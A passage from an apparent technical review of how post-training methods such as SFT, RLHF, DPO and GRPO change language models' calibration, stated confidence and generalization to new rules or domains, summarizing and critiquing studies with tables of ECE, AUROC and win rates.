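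A low ECE after rescaling doesn't prove that the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this more directly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If AUROC were the same before and after post-training, post-training would have preserved this separation.

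### Choosing a format and choosing an answer

A base model may respond to a multiple-choice question with something other than a letter, such as the start of an explanation. He and colleagues therefore split the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ into two factors:

$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,F)\;p(F\mid x),$$

where $F$ is the format, here an answer that begins with a letter. Suppose a base model gives all the letters together a probability of 0.40, and B has 0.28 of that. B's share among the letters is 0.70. If B is right 70% of the time, the model's choice between answers is perfectly calibrated, but its raw confidence of 0.28 looks far too low.

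This explains what He and colleagues found in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without example questions in the prompt, the base models were underconfident. With five worked examples, they nearly always answered with a letter, and the large ones were well calibrated. The post-trained models were overconfident with or without examples. A comparison without examples can therefore make post-training look harmless, or even helpful, because post-training raises confidence that was too low.

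Averaged over seven tasks, every post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base model. These included the Vicuna family, which its developers made by supervised training on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared (Jin and colleagues list it as an RLHF model). A model can thus become overconfident without reward training of its own, though Vicuna may have copied some of its confidence from ChatGPT, which had been through RLHF.

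Ideally, post-training would teach a model the answer format without changing how it chooses between answers. He et al. tried this by fine-tuning Llama 13B to judge whether two Quora questions were duplicates, with answers written as "(A)" or "(B)", and then testing it on MMLU. When they computed the loss only on the opening bracket, the model learned to answer in the right format and stayed about as well calibrated as the base model given five examples in its prompt. When the loss included the letter, the model became overconfident on MMLU.

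Every case used the ordinary next-token loss, so the difference came from which tokens it covered. The model is probably overconfident because spotting duplicates is easier than answering MMLU questions. High confidence may be justified on the training task but not on harder questions, and nothing in the training data teaches the model where to lower it. The method doesn't extend easily to ordinary assistants, because in a free-form answer no single token separates the format from the content.

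### Instruction tuning and RLHF measured separately

He and colleagues also followed two 7B models through SFT and RLHF. For Llama, they used the SFT and PPO checkpoints from AlpacaFarm, which Kirk and colleagues also used for their instruction-following models. For Llama 2, they ran the fine-tuning themselves. Average confidence on MMLU rose at each stage, whether or not accuracy did. They plot the ECE for each stage but don't give the values.

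Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about RLHF in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA 7B on instruction data for three epochs and measured calibration on MMLU, on general text and on the names of people, places and things in Wikipedia passages. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more epochs made it worse still. Subsequent training with PPO caused no significant further harm, even after three epochs.

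The damage from instruction tuning depended on the data. Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, did the most harm. An equally large sample from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, did less harm. On MMLU, one epoch of OpenAssistant improved calibration relative to the base model, but later epochs reversed the improvement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that OpenAssistant did less harm because its data is more varied, and in their plots Alpaca's answers form tighter clusters. But the datasets also differ in authorship, so Alpaca may have done more harm because its answers came from a model that was already post-trained.

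The training method also affected calibration. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added parameters. With LoRA, calibration on Alpaca changed by only about 0.001 from one epoch to the next, and calibration on MMLU was better after the first epoch than in the base model. Zhu and colleagues also used LoRA for their PPO runs, which casts doubt on their finding that RLHF did little harm to calibration. LoRA may have prevented the harm by limiting how much the model could change. The PPO runs also started from the third-epoch Alpaca model, which was already poorly calibrated, and took their reward from GPT-4's rankings of answers instead of human rankings.

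The two studies may disagree less about RLHF than they seem to. He and colleagues report that confidence rose, while Zhu and colleagues report that calibration error didn't. Both can be true if PPO raises confidence and accuracy by the same amount. Neither study tests full-parameter RLHF on a model that is still well calibrated, which would be the most important test of whether RLHF is to blame for poor calibration.

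### SFT and GRPO on commonsense questions

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with reasoning RL. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 CommonsenseQA questions, then tested them on other CommonsenseQA questions and on OpenBookQA, a science dataset not used in training. The SFT models learned to output the right letter immediately. The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning first and received a reward of 1 for a right answer, with no KL penalty. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the final letter.

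| Model | Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Starting model | 67.5% | 0.299 | 78.8% | 0.190 |
| | SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 79.2% | 0.046 |
| | GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 86.2% | 0.115 |
| Qwen3-4B | Starting model | 77.0% | 0.210 | 88.4% | 0.107 |
| | SFT | 79.1% | 0.088 | 89.8% | 0.048 |
| | GRPO | 81.8% | 0.170 | 92.8% | 0.067 |
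| Qwen3-8B | Starting model | 80.5% | 0.168 | 91.6% | 0.072 |
| | SFT | 81.3% | 0.060 | 91.8% | 0.043 |
| | GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 94.4% | 0.049 |

SFT had the lowest ECE in every comparison, and GRPO had the highest accuracy. GRPO also lowered ECE, but only because the models got more answers right. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, the smallest model's average confidence on CommonsenseQA was 0.97 before GRPO and 0.98 after, even though its accuracy rose.

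GRPO therefore preserved overconfidence that the starting models already had. Yaldiz and colleagues call these models "base", but they had probably already been through post-training, because they write reasoning traces and their names lack the "Base" that Qwen uses for its pretrained-only releases. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each CommonsenseQA training question, the final letter had a probability above 0.99 in at least 97% of the answers from every starting model, so GRPO had almost no less confident answers to reinforce.

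This happens because the model chooses the final letter to match the reasoning it has just written. Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another question that led to a different letter. On CommonsenseQA, the model switched to that letter in 92% to 99% of cases, again with near certainty. The letter's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to it and is a poor guide to whether it is right. A model might reason its way to A in 60% of attempts and to B in 40%, and still give the final letter a probability of 0.99 every time, so its uncertainty would show only in the variation between attempts.

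This makes the comparison between SFT and GRPO unfair, because the SFT models answered without reasoning, while the GRPO models copied the letter from text they had already generated. It would be fairer to measure the GRPO models' confidence by how often their sampled answers agree.

Yaldiz and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by adding a loss on the final letter alone. The loss rewards a probability of 1 for that letter after a right answer and an even split over the options after a wrong one. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy, while the 4B model's fell from 0.170 to 0.129 and its accuracy dropped by 2.7 points. A model that minimizes this loss is still somewhat overconfident. If it is right 75% of the time and there are four options, it gives its letter a probability of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.81.

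### Why the verdicts on SFT differ

Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually harms calibration, and He and colleagues found that SFT always raises confidence, but Yaldiz and colleagues found that SFT greatly improves calibration. All three results can hold because "SFT" refers to different training in each case. Yaldiz and colleagues started with an overconfident model and trained it to choose the right letter on questions much like the test questions. In that setting, the next-token loss moves confidence toward the model's accuracy. Instruction data contains few such questions and mostly teaches the model to write fluent, definite answers.

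The duplicate-question experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation. They also trained directly on answer letters, but they started with a calibrated base model and tested it on a very different task, and the training made it overconfident. Whether SFT helps or harms calibration seems to depend on how overconfident the model is at the start and how closely the training questions match the test. None of these studies varied the two factors separately, for example by fine-tuning a true base model on CommonsenseQA and testing it on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU.

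The clearest remaining disagreement is about how early instruction tuning affects calibration on MMLU. Zhu et al. saw calibration improve in the first epoch and suggest that the model had become better at following the prompt, which already contained five examples. Under the account given by He et al., such a gain would come from the model learning the answer format, while its choice between answers would become overconfident from the start. Measuring the probability of answering with a letter separately from the choice between letters at each epoch would show which account is right.

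### Current models

The GPT-4 finding still holds for many open models. In 2026 tests, all four of Jin and colleagues' models were overconfident, by amounts that differed almost sixfold, and so were the Qwen3 models. But these models have at most eight billion parameters, and some date from 2023, so the results don't show how well calibrated the largest current systems are.

The companies that build those systems rarely publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They call the check illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

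Outside researchers can partly fill the gap by testing the finished models. They can ask a model how confident it is or count how often its sampled answers agree, and some services also return token probabilities. But repeating OpenAI's comparison requires the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer letters, and the developers of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini don't release their base models. If a finished model is overconfident, outsiders can't tell whether post-training caused it. If it is well calibrated, post-training may have preserved the calibration from pretraining, or the developers may have damaged it and then repaired it.

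Researchers can make the comparison themselves for open models such as Olmo 3. They would need to test every checkpoint without reasoning, because an answer letter that follows a chain of reasoning has a probability near 1 almost regardless of whether it is right.

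## Calibration of sampled answers and reasoning traces

The probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice letters don't work for open questions, and they are not very informative after a chain of reasoning. In these cases, researchers measure confidence from repeated samples, token probabilities along the reasoning, or a number the model writes out.

Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. They take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the answer from that group is right.

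### Why pretraining could calibrate whole answers

Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that pretraining calibrates whole answers relies on a correction that would lower a miscalibrated model's loss. Take all the questions on which the model's confidence is $c$. On each one, multiply the probability of every answer in the leading group by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If the leading answer is right on a share $a$ of these questions, the average loss changes by

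$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\big(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\big) - a\,\tau .$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 0.6, the best $\tau$ is about −0.44. The slope is zero, and no correction helps, only when confidence equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any way of grouping the answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rescaling argument with a single probability threshold, which gives a weaker form of calibration.

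The assumption that pretraining has already made every easy correction is less certain. An earlier theorem supports a related claim about networks that reach the lowest possible loss for their size, but nobody has proved the assumption for pretraining as developers do it.

How easy the correction is depends on how well the model can predict its own answer. The model writes one token at a time, so to give fewer "Paris" answers it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before any answer exists. Let $g$ be the chance that the finished answer will fall in the leading group if the model writes a particular token next. The corrected probability of that token is its old probability times $1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The token "Paris" has a $g$ near 1 and gets almost the full reduction, while "It's" could still lead to Rome and gets a smaller one.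 The size of $\tau$ also depends on the model's overall confidence, so the model would need an estimate of that confidence before it starts writing.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make the correction if it had access to these values. This is not enough for the argument, because training may never find a correction that the network can represent. The full chain from pretraining to semantic calibration therefore remains a conjecture. It leads to the testable prediction that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

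To test this, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each adapter learned to predict its model's final answers to school mathematics problems from the problem alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also well calibrated. The adapters did worst when the model reasoned before answering and when the smallest model answered in full sentences, and calibration was also poor in those cases.

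### Base models, SFT and DPO

The main test covered more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, using Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the datasets contained mathematics problems and two factual questions, and every prompt included five worked examples. Base models that answered immediately, in a word or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated. Neither size nor accuracy made a clear difference to calibration. A small model that gets few answers right can still be calibrated if its answers are spread widely enough.

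The post-trained versions were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues say that RL instruction tuning systematically breaks calibration, but most of their comparisons can't isolate the effect of RL, because developers usually put such models through several stages. They separate the stages only for Mistral 7B, comparing the base model with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated, and the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. This agrees with the theory, because SFT uses a proper loss and DPO does not.

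The theory seems to conflict with the multiple-choice studies in which SFT made models overconfident, but it doesn't imply that SFT is harmless. It applies to questions that resemble the training data, and fine-tuning on conversations does little to directly train a model to stay calibrated on trivia. It also requires the loss on new data to be close to its minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on held-out data has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop pretraining before that happens. InstructGPT's SFT stage continued for 15 passes over the data after its held-out loss began to rise, so by this account it could have produced an overconfident model even though its loss was proper.

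A single lineage also can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference data. Running more SFT on only the preferred answers from the same pairs would help. The more likely cause would be the loss or the rejected answers if that model stayed calibrated, and the preferred answers if it became overconfident.

### Reasoning before answering

Base models that were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became poorly calibrated when the examples in the prompt showed step-by-step reasoning. The researchers changed only the prompt, so no training stage can have caused the difference. The theory anticipates this result because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer before it starts, which makes the correction that would keep it calibrated hard to learn.

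The base models were underconfident. Suppose that on a typical school problem 30 of 50 reasoning chains reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in the most common answer is then 0.6, but that answer is almost always right, so the calibration error is about 0.4. If further training raised the share of correct chains to 95%, the error would fall to about 0.05, even if the model had learned nothing about its own uncertainty. The sharpening that makes a model overconfident on trivia would therefore improve its calibration here.

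The post-trained models' calibration depended on problem difficulty. When they reasoned, they were underconfident on GSM8K's school math problems and overconfident on a harder set made up mostly of competition problems. On a hard problem, many reasoning chains may make the same mistake, which gives the wrong majority answer high confidence.

A reasoning model that writes out its steps differs from a base model that answers immediately in both training and format, so comparing their calibration doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning RL.

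### SFT, RL and distillation on the same problems

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same mathematics problems and prompt for each. In SFT, the model learned from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct solutions. In reasoning RL, it trained with GRPO, using a reward for right answers and a very small KL penalty. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions while the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token.

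The confidence score at each token is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely next tokens. It is high when one token dominates, because the other 19 are then very improbable. For example, with three candidates instead of 20, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.1, while equal thirds give 1.1. The score isn't a probability, so subtracting accuracy from it doesn't give a calibration error.

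Li and colleagues test whether confidence is higher where the model succeeds, which is ranking, although they describe their results as calibration. A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

The table gives averages over four benchmarks. The AUROC uses the confidence at the first token of the response, and a problem counts as solved if the most frequent sampled answer is right. The last two columns give the accuracy of voting over all 256 sampled solutions and over only the 10% with the highest average confidence.

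| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Vote over all solutions | Vote over the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| After SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| After reasoning RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| After distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reasoning RL gave the worst confidence before reasoning and the most useful confidence after it. Its AUROC before reasoning was 0.320, below the chance level of 0.5, so the RL model tended to be more confident at the start of problems it would fail. RL did not erase the signal, since reversing the ranking would give 0.680, the highest value of all. But a user who trusted the score would be misled, and would have no reason to reverse it without testing the model first.

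The RL model's confidence in right and wrong solutions was almost the same at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. After distillation, the model ended up more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones, which explains why filtering by confidence lowered its accuracy. The SFT model was somewhat more confident in its right solutions for most of the reasoning, so its confidence was useful for abandoning weak solutions early, but not for choosing among finished ones.

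More than four fifths of the gain from 57.4% to 62.8% comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each. This amounts to about five more problems solved out of 60. There was no gain on AMC 2023, and accuracy rose by 3.5 points on MATH500, the largest benchmark. The researchers repeated the sampling five times, which reduces random variation between samples but doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

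The starting model had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't show what any of the methods does to a calibrated base model. SFT and distillation used a stronger model as a teacher, and RL did not. The 256 solutions per problem would have been enough to calculate semantic confidence and its calibration error for all four models, which would have shown directly whether RL made the model more overconfident than SFT did.

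### Confidence stated in words

Users can ask a model how sure it is, though most can't see its token probabilities and rarely sample the same question dozens of times. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested this approach on five assistants and compared each stated probability with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. The table gives the ECE on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

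| Model | Trivia, sampled | Trivia, stated | Science, sampled | Science, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

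Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and the exceptions all involved the two Claude models. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the error further, from 0.234 to 0.065 for ChatGPT on science questions. Asking ChatGPT to reason first made little difference.

A lower calibration error didn't always make the confidence more useful. For Llama-2-70B-Chat on trivia, sampled confidence was too high and had twice the ECE of stated confidence, but it was better at picking out doubtful answers. Tian and colleagues measured this by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the rest, which came to 0.865 with sampled confidence and 0.793 with stated confidence.

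All five models were finished assistants, so these results can't show which stage produced the models' stated confidence. They do show that an assistant can be overconfident in its samples and still have usable information about its own uncertainty. Post-training did not remove that information, at least in these models.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO, with the SFT model as the starting point in each case. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions. The SFT models used a wide range of the scale, while the models with preference training mostly gave scores near the top.

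The researchers then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took answers from a benchmark of human preferences and added a random confidence score to each, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even if people had rejected the answer. Preference datasets seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so reward models have little data from which to learn when a low score is appropriate.

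To improve calibration, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further to score high confidence above low confidence on the answers people chose, and the reverse on those they rejected. PPO with this reward model gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO at similar accuracy. On GSM8K, the Llama model's ECE fell by 6.4 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 2.7. A control that asked for confidence during training but kept the original reward model was less well calibrated, so the improvement came from the changed reward and not just from practice at stating a number.

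Their other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without the stated confidence, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This also lowered the ECE. But the formula is linear in $s$, so the best response to an answer likely to score above average is a confidence of 1, and for one likely to score below average it is 0. A model that fully optimised this reward would never say 0.6, even when it had a 60% chance of being right. The method discourages confidence in poor answers, but its optimum isn't calibrated.

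### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

The same problem can arise without human preferences. Kalai and colleagues analyse tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so "I don't know" is never the best answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for saying "I don't know".

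"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. The proposal rests on an argument about incentives, not an experiment, and a benchmark can shape a model only if its developers train or select for the score. Reasoning RL, however, usually does train on the right-or-wrong grades that this scoring would replace.

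Kalai and colleagues also show why a calibrated base model can still give false answers. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it can be perfectly calibrated by spreading its probability evenly over the year, yet almost every date it gives will be wrong. Training it to say "I don't know" moves it away from the pretraining distribution, but most users would consider the change an improvement.

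Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a different reward directly. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}} - \big(q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{right}}\big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and a confidence of 1 earns 0.2. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing, so the model has no reason to give up accuracy for easy calibration.

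A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it would fail here. At $p = 0.6$, a model that reported its confidence accurately would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It would do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty, once with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and once with the calibration term added. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answer was often uncertain. The other six datasets in the table were not used in training.

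| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the same algorithm, starting model and questions, adding the calibration term to the reward cut calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 at almost the same accuracy. In a second set of runs, on mathematics, the term cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10. These results are the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfidence and that the reward largely determines whether it does. The runs also differed in format, because the model trained with the ordinary reward didn't have to state its confidence until the test. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number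 lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the missing analysis explains little of the difference.

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary RL hurts calibration. Their figures support this on the datasets other than HotpotQA, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but on HotpotQA it fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Accuracy plus ECE again gives an estimate of average confidence. Ordinary RL raised this estimate from about 0.93 to 1.00, or near certainty, on both sets of questions. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points, much as in Yaldiz and colleagues' GRPO runs.

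The base model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated before post-training, even though base models' sampled answers usually are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory doesn't cover stated confidence, and a base model may have seen little training data resembling a prompt that asks for its chance of being right. Since pretraining doesn't calibrate this kind of confidence, post-training has no such calibration to destroy, though a suitable reward can create some.

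Calibrating a model's stated confidence doesn't calibrate its sampled answers. The reward with the calibration term is still highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. If that answer is right 60% of the time, a fully trained model would give it in all 50 samples and state a confidence of 0.6 in each. Its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its semantic confidence would be 1 and its per-input diversity zero.

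## Performance outside the training distribution

Researchers use "generalization" for three different outcomes, and a training method can do well on one and badly on another. After training on algebra problems, for example, a model may solve algebra problems in an unfamiliar notation (the trained skill on new inputs), may become better at programming (transfer to another skill), and may still write summaries as well as before (retention). Kirk and colleagues' win rates on news articles measure only the trained skill. Much of the later debate is about the broader claim that reinforcement learning generalizes and SFT doesn't.

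### New rules for a card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using two tasks whose rules they could change. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images. In the card game, the model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets, answering with compass points in training and with "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always gives the current rule.

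Every run began with some SFT. The researchers then continued from that shared checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of games won, or of navigation steps that were correct, under the new rules.

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
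| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Most of the gap between SFT and RL outside the training distribution comes from SFT's losses. In the text version of the navigation task, SFT lowered performance by almost 80 points and RL raised it by 11. In the card game, RL raised performance by about three points and the model still failed about 85% of the time, so "generalizes" overstates that result.

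RL had a larger advantage when only the images changed. Training on black suits with RL raised the success rate on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training on New York routes with RL raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. However, SFT never matched RL on the card game with images, even under the training rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't help. Its poor result on red suits therefore partly reflects a failure to learn the game itself.

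The RL setup also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text version of the card game, RL with ten rounds of checking gained 6.0 points under the new rule. With one round and the same amount of computation, it gained only 0.5 points, so RL hardly generalized in this game either without repeated feedback.

Chu and colleagues found that their model needed some SFT before RL to learn the response format. When they applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. But when they started RL from a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule, and RL couldn't restore its performance under the new one. How much SFT a model needs before RL depends on the base model, and the Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs started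 without any.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can minimise its loss without using that sentence. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains SFT's failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

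The most informative test used a deliberately inconsistent version of Sokoban. The prompt gave new names for the four moves, but the scoring program accepted only the old ones, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Qwen, trained by SFT on answers alone, solved 93% of these puzzles. It solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles and none when the scoring program used the new names. It could still play Sokoban but no longer followed the instructions. This explanation fits Qwen's card game results less well, because there it did poorly under new rules without reverting to the old one.

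Lin and colleagues then replaced the names of the moves with four random words in each training example and defined the words in the prompt. In other runs, they added written reasoning to the answers. The table shows the percentage of Sokoban puzzles that Qwen solved.

| Training | Original rules | Moves named by letters | Moves named by random symbols | Larger grid | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
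| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 84 | 53 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 73 | 22 | 53 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 97 | 100 | 74 | 40 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90 | 76 | 55 | 34 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the problem with renamed moves, but harder puzzles also required written reasoning. With both, SFT beat RL in every column. When the moves had random symbols for names, however, RL scored 55%, compared with 22% for SFT trained on written reasoning with fixed prompts. RL seems to handle a narrow set of prompts better, which is useful but is a weaker claim than "SFT memorizes."

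The RL baseline was also weak in parts of this comparison. The Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles under the original rules, so it had not learned the task well enough to test its generalization. In the card game, where RL worked properly, SFT on reasoning with varied prompts still did better on every test but one. On that test, which gave Llama five cards instead of four, RL scored 37% and SFT scored 23%.

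Lin and colleagues generated the written reasoning with another model, Qwen3-8B, after training it with RL on the same tasks. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the correct ones. Their results show that SFT can teach a skill that works on new inputs, but RL had helped produce the demonstrations. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. When they trained on answers alone, success with renamed moves typically rose briefly and then collapsed, so a developer without access to the test could easily have stopped at a worse checkpoint.

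*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers a data-based explanation for the gap in models that process images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT data to close it.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

The card game and Sokoban have answers that a program can check. For preference training, the best controlled evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, who also ran the Olmo 3 diversity study. They trained the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with SFT and five preference methods, then tested the models in a domain for which they had used no human preference labels.

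In the summarization test, the preference labels covered Reddit posts and the new domain was news from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a reference. GRPO and PPO both used a reward model of human preferences here, so both count as RLHF. These are the win rates, in percent, for Llama after training on Reddit data alone.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
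|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO have almost the same win rate on news, and DPO has the largest gap only because it does so much better on Reddit posts. The gaps are therefore weak evidence for Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that DPO specialises too much in its training domain and that GRPO prevents this. PPO's negative gap shouldn't count in its favour, since its summaries of Reddit posts were worse than those of the SFT model it started from.

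The ranking of the methods by gap also changed with the base model. For Olmo 3, the gap was 8.3 points for GRPO, 6.5 for PPO, and about one for DPO on Reddit data alone. Neither GRPO nor PPO raised the news win rate more than four points above the base model's 39.1%. On this evidence, no single preference method generalizes best, although all three improved on SFT for Llama.

How the developers used the news articles mattered more. Adding news summaries to the SFT data raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.1% to 57.3%, about the same as after preference training on Reddit data. Karouzos and colleagues also tried pseudo-labelling, which uses a larger model's answers for the new domain as the preferred answers in training. SFT on those answers reached 83.4%, higher than any preference method. The larger model's quality explains only part of this, because SFT on its summaries of Reddit posts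 reached just 44.2% on news. One tenth of the news summaries worked as well as the full set.

This is good advice for adapting a model, but it has little bearing on generalization, since news articles are no longer outside the training distribution once the model has trained on them. Pseudo-labels also greatly reduced diversity for the methods that train on a fixed set of answers. The average embedding distance between summaries of the same text was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labels, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for the fixed-answer methods but stayed at 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

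About 10% of the summaries from the model trained on pseudo-labels followed a fixed pattern that began with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The larger model used the same pattern 10.5% of the time, so the smaller one had learned it from the larger one. The judge's win rates did not reveal this.

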